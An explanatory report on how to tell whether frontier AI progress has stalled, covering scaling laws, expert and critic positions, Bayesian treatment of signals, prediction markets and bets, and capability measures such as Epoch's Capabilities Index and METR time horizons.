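# How to Tell Whether Frontier AI Progress Has Stalled: Lab Strategy, New Approaches and Enterprise Failure as Evidence

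## What it would mean for AI progress to stall

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier models of 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks (programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers) that have learned from enormous amounts of text to write, program, do mathematics and operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have improved them mostly by using more computing power. Critics have predicted for years that this would stop working. Some have said the signs would be that leading labs change strategy, other approaches to AI win important domains, and businesses fail to get value from the AI they have bought.

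By December 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that independent checkers have verified the proof. But AI's abilities are uneven. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle far shorter tasks in the messy work inside AI companies than their scores on benchmarks (standardized tests) imply.

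A stall is a sustained fall in the rate at which frontier capabilities improve, measured against a stated earlier trend. A stalled field can still set records. Suppose the best score on a test rose by 20 points a year for three years and then by 5 points a year for two. Progress on that test stalled, even though each year's best model beat the last. A single disappointing release isn't enough to show a stall. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, brought only marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor, and people again began to talk of AI progress hitting a wall. Frank Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* reports that by November, Google's Gemini 3 models had restored some of the lost faith.

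### How a frontier model gets better

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits a very large body of text into short pieces called tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, because all of them improve its predictions. The pretraining loss is the network's average prediction error on text it wasn't trained on, where lower is better.

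The case for scaling depends on how this error changes with scale. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in Fortune (2025), reported that performance follows a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute (computing power), with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss is roughly proportional to $C^{-a}$, where $C$ is compute and $a$ is a small positive number. Take $a = 0.05$ for illustration. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67 and then to 2.38. The second step takes ten times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by less. These diminishing returns are part of the law, so a sign of trouble would be a drop smaller than the curve predicts.

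Post-training turns the pretrained predictor into a model that reasons and carries out tasks. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and, increasingly, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt (for example, by running a program's tests), and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Post-training produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

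Developers can also use more computation when somebody runs the finished model. The model can reason for longer, or it can produce many candidate solutions for another program to choose from. In their late 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called this inference scaling and expected it to help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. It should help little in translating into a language whose idioms the model never learned, since reasoning cannot supply them. In their own experiments with the many-candidates method, when the checker was slightly imperfect, performance in many realistic coding settings peaked at about ten attempts and then declined.

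The scaling paradigm is the practice of improving language models mainly by adding computing power and data, whether in pretraining, in reinforcement learning or when the model is in use. The modest claim for it is that adding more will keep improving the models. The ambitious claim, known by the slogan "scale is all you need", is that adding more would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Many writers use "scaling" to mean only bigger pretraining runs. By that definition, a lab that moves its money from pretraining to reinforcement learning has given up on scaling, even though it is still scaling in the wider sense.

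### Four claims behind one word

Someone who thinks AI has hit a wall may believe any of the following:

1. The pretraining claim: adding data and compute to pretraining brings smaller gains than the earlier trend would predict.
2. The slowdown claim: frontier capabilities as a whole are improving more slowly than before.
3. The ceiling claim: language models can never do certain important things, whatever their size.
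4. The payoff claim: AI does not earn back what companies spend on it.

Only the slowdown claim describes a stall, and each of the four can be true while the other three are false.

OpenAI's pretraining appears to have stalled for a time while its models' capabilities kept growing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Mowshowitz, points out that the pretraining measurements OpenAI published in 2026 barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Nothing in this history requires a ceiling on capabilities or a loss-making industry. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so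 the claim that it has stalled looked right for those years but looks wrong for 2026.

The slowdown claim could be true by itself if the labs agreed to hold back. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in November 2026 for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Under a binding cap, capabilities would improve more slowly, but each unit of compute would still improve them as much as before. The cap would not reveal anything that language models cannot learn, and the companies might well make more profit because they would spend less.

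The ceiling claim is the hardest to distinguish from a stall, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explained the difference when he corrected his own wording. In 2023 he called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning that he expected large language models to level off before they became transformative AI, the kind that would radically change the world. In June 2026 he kept that opinion but took back the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats the version before it, but none of them is going to take over the world. In his view, language models may or may not keep getting better at some things, but they will always be bad at others that matter enough to stop them from transforming the world.

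A ceiling is a level that a method cannot pass however much data and computing power it gets. One skill can have a ceiling while another keeps improving. Byrnes's other example shows why people confuse a ceiling with a stall. If a test is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine's score will level off at 50%. Whether a ceiling looks like a stall depends on what the test includes.

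On the payoff claim, Narayanan and colleagues cite the web as a precedent. Its underlying technology had mostly solidified by the mid-1990s, but web applications took another one to two decades to realize its potential. Something similar could be happening with AI. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey, recorded a jump from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Yet The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, was still in single digits in nearly every business department. Low adoption does not show that agents lose money, but firms cannot have earned much from agents that few of them use.

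### Who has held which claim

Marcus has made three of these claims at different times. His March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, makes two arguments that later debate has tended to merge. The first is that scaling laws are only observations and might fail, much as Moore's law (the long trend of improvement in computer chips) arguably began to slow. He wrote that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. The second is that scaling had made models better at predicting words, which he considered different from comprehension. Larger models of the day were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit variables and rules of ordinary software, and cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural-network entries by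 3 to 1.

The essay has aged badly as a warning that progress was about to fade. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not reach AGI, and on that reading the question is still open. He has since conceded a good deal. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it may not generalize. The proof took months of guidance from an expert. It also relied on Lean, a symbolic system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Biology and business have no equivalent. Marcus adds that AI is still too untrustworthy for many applications and not profitable enough to justify the investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, draws the opposite lesson in a passage that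 Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including building better AI. The two disagree mainly about how much of the work that matters can be reliably tested.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, holds the ceiling claim with few qualifications. He considers language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but thinks they will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His company, AMI, is building "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. The Riemann proof did not change his mind. He replied in a post, included in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that AI still cannot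 drive a car in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. One commenter answered that driverless cars already carry customers. That objection addresses LeCun's point in a way that more theorems would not, because skill with symbols need not carry over to the physical world.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of the startup Safe Superintelligence, mostly makes the claim about pretraining. In late 2024 he told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to one of discovery, a remark that Narayanan and colleagues quote as a sign that the industry had changed its view. A year later he dated the periods differently, with research from 2012 to 2020, scaling from 2020 to 2025 and research again from 2026, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Still, in July 2026 his company agreed to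 take enough Nvidia hardware to multiply its training capacity by ten because, he said, it had research that deserved to be scaled (Exame, *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA*, 2026). He seems to think that scaling the old method yields less than it did, but that a better method would also be worth scaling.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that publishes an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years. Its third report, by 12 people under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, came out in November 2026. The panel finds that good unused training data is getting scarce and that the computing power for frontier models has become too expensive. It therefore expects the next advances to come from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer before they answer. It also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way",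 since the effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. The panel does not infer a stall from either finding, although readers might from the headline of Constantin (2026), which covers both: *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel's takeaways, listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, include that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it holds, the next five should be just as surprising. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 had described capability as "accelerating, not plateauing", a description repeated in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. The two Stanford reports are consistent if scaling is treated as only one source of progress.

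Hardly anyone in this group says outright that progress has slowed. Naam comes closest, finding that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts imply. This is stronger evidence against the forecasts than for a stall, because growth can fall short of a forecast and still be as fast as before. Some of those forecasts also extend a trend in benchmark tasks rather than real work.

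Others see no limit near. Elon Musk took the Riemann proof to mean that superintelligence had arrived. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that a lack of raw intelligence was not holding models back in other fields, and that they would soon automate their own improvement. Both men have large commercial interests in AI. But Wang concedes that models need domain knowledge, context and know-how to be useful in those other fields, which is close to what many skeptics say about the payoff.

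Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, holds a view between the two camps. He told The Guardian, in an interview that Landymore summarizes, that there is "a clear possibility" of hitting a wall, meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. He said this could cause a financial crash, because the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace. But he called a stall a "minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely. Even if a stall is improbable, it could be expensive enough to justify some effort to detect it early.

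### The three proposed signals

All three signals appear in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, an essay Marcus wrote after the NeurIPS machine-learning conference of December 2025. He reported that prominent researchers were turning against pure scaling, and cited an MIT study that found 95% of companies were seeing little return on generative AI. He also argued that it was time for world models and for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to symbolic rules, but he did not report that any new approach had already won out.

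A change in lab strategy, such as moving money and staff away from larger pretraining runs, is most directly evidence about the pretraining claim. If another approach succeeds in an important domain where language models have failed, that is evidence about the ceiling claim. Enterprise failure, meaning corporate AI projects that produce no value for the companies that run them, is evidence about the payoff claim. Only the slowdown claim describes a stall, and none of these three signals is direct evidence about it. Inferring a stall from any of them also requires a reason to believe that the signal is more likely if progress has stalled than if it has not.

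## How to turn an observation into a test

People can compare how often a signal appears in stalls and in other periods only if they agree on when it has appeared. Users of Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, ran into this problem with *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall by EOY 2025?* (EOY means "end of year"). One commenter expected a slowdown before the end of 2025 but did not know whether it would count as a wall, since progress might be "greatly slowed" or only "somewhat slowed". Someone could predict AI progress correctly and still not know how to bet on that question.

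A usable indicator needs a quantity to measure, a data source, a threshold, a date, and an advance statement of what would count against the claim. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja comes close by giving an 85% probability that a frontier system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, by the end of August 2026. A best score of 88% on that date would clearly have counted against the forecast. The forecast lacks only a named source for the score, which matters because labs and outside testers often get different results from the same model.

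People most often leave out the advance statement of what would count as evidence for or against a stall. Without it, they can read almost any event in AI as a sign of either a stall or progress, as happens when a lab moves money from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

### Rewriting "labs are pivoting"

"Labs are pivoting" meets none of these requirements. It leaves open which labs, away from what, and by how much. Training compute is a quantity that outsiders can at least estimate, and the research group Epoch AI publishes such estimates. Manifold users have already bet on whether Epoch AI would estimate that some training run had used more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). But one enormous run by one company would settle that question, whatever the other labs did. A question about pivoting has to compare several labs with their own past, for example like this:

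> Will at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use less computing power to train their largest model of 2027 than they used for their largest earlier model? The source is Epoch AI's published estimates as of 31 March 2028, and "largest" means the model with the highest estimate. If at least two companies used less, the answer is yes. If at least two used as much or more, the answer is no, and the claim that labs are pivoting has failed. Otherwise, for instance if estimates are missing, the question is void.

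A stranger could resolve this question in a few minutes, but the estimates cover all training, so a lab that moved half its compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning would count as not having pivoted. Asking about pretraining alone would fix that, but labs rarely publish the split, so the question would probably be voided. Traders are familiar enough with such technicalities to have coined an insult for people who lose "an otherwise-prescient bet" on one, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. A yes would establish only that two labs had trained smaller models, and how strongly that suggests a stall would have to be estimated separately.

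### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The calculation starts from a base rate, which is how often an event happens in similar cases. If progress stalled in one of every twenty comparable periods, 5% is a reasonable prior, which is the probability of a stall before anyone looks at the signal.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the signal. It is how many times more probable the observation is if progress has stalled than if it has not:

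$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{stall})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no stall})}$$

The fraction's denominator is also a base rate. It is how often the signal appears when progress has not stalled, and commentators tend to skip it. A report that many corporate AI projects fail is weak evidence of a stall if about as many failed in the years when models were improving fastest.

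Bayes' theorem joins the two:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% prior means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

In this invented example, the prior probability of a stall is 5%, and a signal appears in 60% of stalls and 30% of other periods. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.30 = 2, so the signal raises the odds of a stall from 1/19 to 2/19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 are stalls, and 30 of those show the signal. Of the other 950 periods, 285 also show it. The signal therefore appears in 315 periods, and 30 of them, or about 9.5%, are stalls.

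If the probability of a stall starts at 5%, a signal that is twice as common in stalls as in other periods leaves it below 10%. Raising it to 50% would take a signal with a likelihood ratio of 19, such as one that appears in 95% of stalls and 5% of other periods. Even a dramatic signal doesn't change the probability if it is equally common in both, because its likelihood ratio is 1.

If a signal would count as evidence for a stall, a year without it has to count as evidence against one. In the example, the signal is absent in 40% of stalls and 70% of other periods. The ratio for not seeing it is 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57, which lowers the probability of a stall from 5% to about 2.9%.

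Suppose three signals of this strength appear. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the odds become 8/19, and the probability is about 30%. If the second and third only repeat the first, as when two newspapers cover the same survey, the probability is still 9.5%. Independence here means that seeing one signal doesn't make the others more likely, either during a stall or in a period without one. Strategy changes and failed projects could easily violate this condition, because a credit squeeze might make labs cut their training runs and companies cancel AI projects in the same quarter, with no change in what the models can do. For signals like these, the probability would usually fall somewhere between 9.5% and 30%.

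Nobody has measured these ratios for AI stalls, but a study of a related question suggests that single indicators tend to be weak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examined two groups who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median pair of forecasters was 22.7 percentage points apart. One of the best near-term indicators the project found, which resolves in 2030, would be expected to close about 1.2 points of that gap. Indicators of a stall should do better, because a stall is much closer to next year's model releases than a catastrophe by 2100 is to a 2030 indicator, but any single one is still unlikely to settle the matter.

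### Leading and lagging signals

A leading signal changes before a change in frontier capabilities becomes visible, and a lagging signal changes afterwards. A lab knows how its latest training run went months before the public sees the model, so a sudden change in its plans can be a leading signal. Enterprise returns are a lagging signal, because a company reporting poor results this year probably bought last year's model and spent months installing it. If progress stopped tomorrow, returns could keep improving for years while firms learned to use what they had.

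Leading signals give earlier warning but are usually less reliable than lagging ones, because outsiders see only part of them and have to guess at the reasons behind them. Both are worth watching, but a lagging signal should count against the models in use during the period it covers, not against today's.

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman tried to assemble a list of leading indicators in January 2025, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He described the slowest and the fastest future he could argue for and looked for the places where they differ. In the slow one, the simple scaling of data and model size sputters out. Reasoning models go on setting records, but only on neat tasks with clear answers, and by 2035 AI has had no earth-shaking effect. In the fast one, machine-generated training data works well, AI speeds up AI research, and several new breakthroughs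 arrive. Even then Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. (He defines AGI by its economic effect, as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.)

He wrote that in the fast future, many of the indicators should show major progress in 2025 and "more or less all of them in 2026". The year is nearly over, so we should now be able to check most of them.

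| Newman's indicator | Answer by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Progress in reasoning is real, sustained and broad | Yes in mathematics and software; less clear elsewhere |
| Training methods extend to tasks without clear right answers | Partly |
| AI handles work too messy for one chat session | Partly |
| Fewer silly mistakes, more resistance to trickery | Open: no threshold |
| Wide adoption of AI agents | No, on the latest Stanford figures |
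| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Yes, at a disputed pace |
| Use spreads beyond early adopters | Open: no threshold |
| A larger model improves on many fronts at once, preferably by the end of 2025 | Yes, but late at OpenAI |
| Capital spending on data centers grows geometrically | Yes |
| At least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models | Disputed: no agreed judge |

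The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is about the strongest possible evidence on the first indicator for mathematics. For software, the evidence includes METR's estimates of AI agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

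METR's tasks are software tasks, though, and Newman wanted to see people hand longer jobs to AI in real use. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI are closer to what Newman had in mind. They show that task length grew, but more slowly than forecasters had projected, so the answer is yes, but a weaker yes than it would be based on METR's numbers alone.

The evidence is thinner for open-ended work. *Hurtling through 2026* checks, during the year, a list written in advance of what AI might do by the end of the year, with a low and a high version of each feat. The high version for games was an original text adventure, made from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least ten hours of play as good as an admired human-made one. AI was clearly not there yet. This result reflects one person's taste, but such tasks have to be judged by taste, and few better measures exist.

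OpenAI's pretraining started improving again only with GPT-5.3, after Newman's preferred deadline for a larger and broadly better model had passed. The evidence on spending was clearer. According to a market summary on Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, the largest cloud companies planned $725 billion in capital spending on AI infrastructure, and spending in the first quarter of 2026 rose 73% to $174 billion.

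On a strict reading, 2026 falls short of "more or less all". But the clearest miss is agent adoption, and Newman had made an exception for it in advance because inertia, regulation and entrenched interests could hold adoption back without slowing the development of AI itself. He added that inertia might also be a sign that AI is still too inflexible to fit into existing work, so the exception doesn't automatically excuse the miss. A larger limitation is that failing the list would support the slow scenario, in which models keep improving on many things for a decade, rather than a stall. The table omits the indicator Newman considered most important, how much AI speeds up AI research, because he doubted that anyone outside the labs could see it.

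### Probabilities that people have put on a slowdown

The number from the best-known expert panel turned out to mean something other than what was reported. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts and reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels" by 2030. But according to the question reproduced in the post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, respondents had to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress, at the end of 2030, "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

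That is a forecast of a vote share. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure of it both answer 30%, so nobody can work out the probability from the answer. The institute corrected its text after titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the first post's author pressed the point. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 28% of panelists to say that the world looks most like the slow scenario.

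The slow scenario also assumes continued progress. In it, AI can do roughly half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, make three-minute songs as good as a major label's, and unload dishwashers in some homes. The critical post considers this level of ability close to AGI, but one of the survey's designers replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached it in 2025. Because people interpret the scenario so differently, a vote for "slow" could reflect very different views about the rate of progress.

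A later survey by the same institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), did ask for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public gave the chance that each of three scenarios would most closely match the world in 2030. Economists gave the slow scenario 39%, AI experts 38%, superforecasters 45% and the public 41% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). But that scenario again includes a good deal of progress, and "most closely match" also covers every future slower than the one described, so the chance of an actual stall is some unknown part of that 40% or so.

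The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a scenario called "Progress stalls", developed by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In it, rapid gains stop and capabilities stay largely unchanged through 2030. Possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing resources, a large fall in investment and a lack of algorithmic breakthroughs. The OECD considers this one of four plausible futures but doesn't assign it a probability.

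The closest thing to a test for a slowdown is a prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Traders forecast the "best-fit doubling time for METR-HRS frontier models" at the end of 2026, where METR-HRS is the set of tasks. A model counts as frontier if it set a new record on release. The person resolving the question takes the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months, fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons against their release dates, and divides ln 2 by the slope.

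The answer depends heavily on which earlier trend is used for comparison. One comment on the market puts the doubling time at 3.7 months for the year before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. At one point in 2026, traders gave about a 46% chance to a doubling time of four months or longer, which would be at least slightly slower, and only a 5% chance to one longer than seven months. Even at seven months, the time horizon would more than triple in a year, compared with more than ninefold growth at 3.7 months. Another commenter noticed that METR had revised its late-2025 figures upward. This better measurement of the earlier models makes growth in 2026 look slower than it was.

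Traders thought an outright halt was much less likely. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses a single capability score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. It resolves to the "highest ECI score reported by Epoch AI as of December 31, 2026". The leading model scored 154 in mid-December 2025, and traders gave a 1.8% chance that the highest score would be below 155. Play-money prices are rough at such extremes, but people who follow AI closely have a decent record on similar questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research.

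Traders in another market, Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, put a 24% chance on both significant human action to halt AI and an "apparent pause in increasing AI capabilities of at least 12 months". Under the rules, the judgment will be subjective. A yes would not show whether the technology had reached its limits.

Questions about an AI crash attract more money and measure capabilities hardly at all. Polymarket, where traders use real money, defined a burst bubble as any three of six events within 90 days:

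- Nvidia's stock closes 50% below its record.
- A semiconductor fund closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at $1.00 or lower for five days.
- One of five named hardware suppliers closes 50% below its record.

All six could happen while models kept getting better. The Polymarket price for a burst by the end of 2026 was 20.4% on June 16, according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026), and a later copy of the market's page shows 12%. Some of that fall would have happened without any good news, because less time was left for a crash. The definition of a burst matters as much as the date. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026* would count a sustained 20% fall in seven large technology stocks, a far more ordinary event than Nvidia losing half its value.

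Public bets have the same weaknesses. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, set out theirs in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027, "as determined by our panel of judges". Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage would give $20,000, so he needs to be about 91% confident for the bet to be worth taking. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in early 2025. The bet measures whether AI reaches a level of ability by a set date, so Marcus could win even if progress accelerated every month until then and AI systems could perform seven of the tasks.

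*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet that failed in a more instructive way. Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash against $25,000 from Marcus (a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus), which implies a 16.67% chance of a crash. They defined a crash as at least two of the following: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt put the chance at 25% and later at 12.5%, while Marcus put it at about 4%.

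By early 2026 a crash as the bet defined it had become impossible. A commenter on the bet's LessWrong page pointed out that OpenAI's revenue for 2025 alone was $13.1 billion. Both companies had also already passed their thresholds for 2026. Marcus asked for payment. But Remmelt had thought that a crash would most plausibly hit investment, and that customers might keep paying for their subscriptions through it. Revenue would fall late in that kind of crash, if it fell at all. The two had chosen revenue because it is public and easy to verify, so the bet had a quantity, a threshold and a date, but it did not test what Remmelt believed.

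## Measuring whether capabilities are still rising

A direct test for a stall needs a capability score that stays comparable for several years. No single benchmark lasts that long, because once every new model nearly aces it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, its scores can't show further progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures time horizons.

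### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded. Every model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Every benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

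where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope controls how quickly scores climb around that point. Take a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4. Models with capabilities of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 would score about 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The steps in capability are equal, but the last one adds only 10 points to the score, and another step of the same size would add less than 2.

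The approach resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. The ECI uses average scores on whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable.

Capability, difficulty and slope cannot be observed directly, so a program estimates them together by finding the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models tested on three or fewer. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if a third model shares benchmarks with each of them.

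The equation does not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the zero and the unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. A gain of 14 points is 70% of the gap between those two models.

A single number can't show how a model's performance varies across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it nearly double the influence. Scores also change as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in an earlier Epoch AI dataset, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1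 in the September 2026 data. Revisions of about a point matter quite a lot when measuring progress over three months, though they matter little over three years.

### Time horizons

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the three sets of tasks in METR's original study. The easiest set has 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest includes research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It runs each AI model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

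This is nearly the same model as the ECI's, except that task difficulty is based on how long skilled people take instead of being estimated from the AI models' own scores. A reader who has never seen the fit can understand an hour of skilled work, but not an ECI point.

Whether a model shows progress can depend on the success rate used to measure it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The 80% figure alone would have shown no progress. The range for the 50% estimate extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from having so little test data.

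The two measures mostly agree about which models are better and by how much. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But both rely heavily on programming tasks, so a change of pace in both is weaker evidence than the same change in two unrelated measures would be.

### Finding a change of pace

The usual way to locate a suspected change in the pace of progress is to plot the best score so far against time and try every plausible date. For each date, a program fits one straight line to the earlier points and another to the later ones, then adds up the squared distances between the points and the lines. The date with the smallest total is the estimated breakpoint.

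Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one because they have more adjustable numbers, so the analyst has to correct for this when comparing them. One option is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes every extra adjustable number. Another is to fit both versions to older data and check which better predicts the newer data.

Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, when the frontier's growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of the paper's units per year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. On the ECI's published scale, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points per year before April 2024 and 15 after. It also found that time horizons started growing 40% faster in October 2024, equivalent to the doubling time falling from seven months to five.

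Other estimates of the change in time horizons are larger. METR's original study suggested that growth may have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. After METR revised its tasks for 2026, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones, the new estimates implied growth of about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old seven-month doubling time (*METR Time Horizons*). On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly twice the pace. It is therefore fairly certain that growth has sped up, but unclear by how much.

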